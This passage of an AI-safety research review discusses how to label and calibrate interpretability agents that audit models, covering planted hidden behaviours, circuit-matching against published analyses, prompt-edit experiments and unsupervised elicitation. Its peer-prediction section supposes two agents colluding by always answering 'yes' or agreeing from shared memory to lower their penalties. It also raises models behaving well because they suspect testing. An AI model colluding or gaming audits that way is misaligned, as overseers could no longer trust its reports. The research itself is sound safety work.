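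Fornasiere and colleagues describe their experiment as a worst case because the quirk was fully present before the oracle's training began. An oracle built from an early version of a model might still detect behaviours that emerged gradually afterwards.

If such an oracle reported "nothing found", it would be making a confident error. The auditor might conclude that the model is clean, whereas an abstention would show that the oracle cannot answer. Calibration training on planted targets might not correct this error. If researchers build an oracle from an ordinary model and then plant new behaviours in copies of that model, the oracle never has to report behaviours that the original model already had. It could be well calibrated on every planted behaviour and still miss those. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend also testing oracles on the exact model they were built from, which would expose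 the problem if that model had a planted behaviour.

### Published analyses as labels

Without planted answers, researchers need another way to mark claims right or wrong, and an obvious one is to compare them with the published work of human experts. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's results with published analyses of six circuit tasks, which included completing acronyms, choosing a number greater than another, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits ranged from 8 attention heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in LLaMA-7B.

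For each task, the agent received 20 prompts and a list of the components in the circuit. It investigated each component separately, using about 14 tool calls on average, and described what the component does. A second step grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 then tried to match each description to one of the roles in the published analysis, and a description counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the right role.

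The agent often agreed with the experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. Agreement therefore did not show that letting the agent choose its own experiments had helped.

Some of the published labels were also doubtful. Experts had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box-tracking task, several heads that experts had grouped as fetching an object's value did not consistently do so. A reward for matching the published label would have penalised an agent for reporting these exceptions.

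Memory is a further problem. Claude, the model behind the agent, could already recall the Mary-and-John circuit, and GPT-5, the grader, could recall parts of it. Claude's recall was easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during its investigations, and its explanations were imperfect and mostly avoided the published terms. On tasks it did not openly recall, Claude could often guess something close to the published answer.

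To test how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed each result with a shuffled version of itself. This is a milder form of the test that withholds or swaps an agent's evidence. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled part exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so the agent was using its results at least in part. Accuracy may have held at lower noise levels because the agent relied on memory or because it could still make out the pattern.

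### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The researchers swap each set in turn and measure how far the model's next-word probabilities move, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

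$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right).$$

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The *silhouette score* measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-pass system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
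| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones everywhere, so the score reflects something real. The score also tended to be higher when the agent's groups matched the published ones, although there was almost no relationship on Pythia-160M.

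The score assesses the groups, not the explanations, so an agent could correctly group two heads and describe both wrongly. But a swap could test the narrower claim that two heads are interchangeable on a task. If an agent states 80% confidence in that claim, a program can swap the heads and use a proper scoring rule to score that confidence against the result. Haklay and colleagues did not train an agent this way.

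### Predicting the effect of an experiment

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour, at a much larger scale. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real user prompts and tests what causes it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` and wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the misleading names were probably responsible.

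Each edit produces a claim of the form "this change would alter how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15, and they discard cases in between. The label comes from running the target again, so it doesn't depend on whether the investigating agent understood the behaviour or whether an expert has studied it. One training set of 28,330 investigations cost about $26,000.

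The researchers used these claims to test three tools: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders, and feature dictionaries with written labels. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then stated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the tools. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the changes in AUROC from adding a tool ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings tried, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

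The same kinds of tools had helped agents audit planted models. In a secret-word model, the hidden word appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation, so an agent can look for anything out of place. In the `randomNum` case, the cause is already visible, and the agent needs to learn that the parameter names lead to the error. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. This is direct evidence that success on planted targets does not necessarily carry over to natural behaviour, though it covers only tools that read activations, not tools that intervene on them.

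An agent may also reach a correct explanation with little help from the tool. The researchers took four published cases in which an autoencoder had helped to explain a strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A reward for how well evidence supports a claim would need to subtract what an agent could have guessed from the description alone.

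The labels are still useful for training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to such claims about their own behaviour. Both improved on new investigations, including ones from a different source of prompts, and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC. They also improved at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, a task the training did not cover. But a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did, so the training does not seem to give a model special access to its own workings.

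Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. On new investigations, these explanations helped weak models predict the target's behaviour but misled strong models, because the explanations often included confident, specific predictions that were wrong.

Researchers could use the same labels with a proper scoring rule to reward an agent for stating calibrated confidence about natural behaviour. They would first have to change the mix of claims, because half the claims in the test set are true, half are false, and borderline cases are left out. An agent trained on a similar set would probably be too confident about arbitrary edits. The labels also cover only the effects of changing a prompt. For claims about components, the agent could predict the result of a patching experiment before running it. Neither approach covers questions that no clean experiment can settle, such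 as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

### Agreement between agents

A second agent's report might provide a label when no experiment can. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) developed *peer prediction* for a similar problem, the rating of products and services. The method pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's report.

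Suppose a claim about an attention head has a 50% chance of being true, and two agents test it separately. Each test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and the agents' errors are independent. If agent A's test comes out positive, the chance that agent B's does too is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68 .$$

If B is honest, the chance that B will say "yes" is 0.68 when A's test is positive and 0.32 when it is negative. A reports only "yes" or "no". The researcher converts a "yes" into a prediction of 0.68 that B will say "yes", and a "no" into a prediction of 0.32, then applies the Brier score. When A's test is positive, A's average penalty is 0.218 for reporting "yes" and 0.347 for reporting "no". A therefore does best by reporting honestly if B does too, and the researcher can score the report without knowing whether the claim is true.

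However, other outcomes are also stable. If both agents always say "yes", each has a penalty of 0.32², or 0.102, which is less than the penalty for honest answers. They could also base their answers on something they both recognise, such as a claim's resemblance to a published circuit, and agree every time without consulting their experiments.

Agents that share a base model make this more likely. They have similar memories, so their errors aren't independent, and a false claim that seems plausible to one will often seem plausible to the other. If they are copies of the same model in training, each update changes both, so one can't be counted on to stay honest if the other doesn't. Using models from different developers would help, but Claude and GPT-5 both recalled the Mary-and-John circuit. The researcher also needs to know how accurate the tests are to calculate figures like 0.68. Estimating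 that accuracy on planted targets would bring back the original problem of whether the estimate holds elsewhere.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Another option is *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which means training on cases with known answers and hoping that the result carries over to harder ones. Training on planted targets for use on ordinary models is an example. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels. It might instead look for a direction in a model's activations that separates statements from their opposites.

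Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, under conditions that earlier benchmarks had mostly avoided. The methods scored statements for truth, using either prompts or small classifiers that read activations, and none did well under all the conditions.

Some methods tracked a feature more prominent than truth. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A confidence reward could similarly lead an agent to rely on the strong trace left by narrow fine-tuning instead of evidence about the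 particular behaviour.

The researchers also tried unbalanced data, where the task was to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, the best unsupervised methods reached an AUROC of at most 0.75. The imbalance could not affect an easy-to-hard classifier, which was trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. This classifier reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

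The test closest to abstention mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. Mathematics would account for 50% of the total variance if the scores for both kinds of statement were equally spread out, and no easy-to-hard or unsupervised method got above 60%. Some of these methods still ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, so doing well on answerable questions did not prevent overconfidence on unanswerable ones. In one example from the accompanying post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a prompting method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

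Combining the two approaches, or averaging many classifiers, helped in some cases but not reliably. None of the methods involved reinforcement learning or written confidence, so the results are only indirect evidence about calibration training. The researchers' main warning, that a method can fail without anyone noticing where no labels exist, still applies to such training.

Researchers could use targets with known answers to test how an agent might perform on ordinary models. They could train the agent on narrowly fine-tuned models, then test its confidence on models that learned their behaviour from another model's answers, on oracles built from the model under study, and on a set where only 5% of targets have anything to find.
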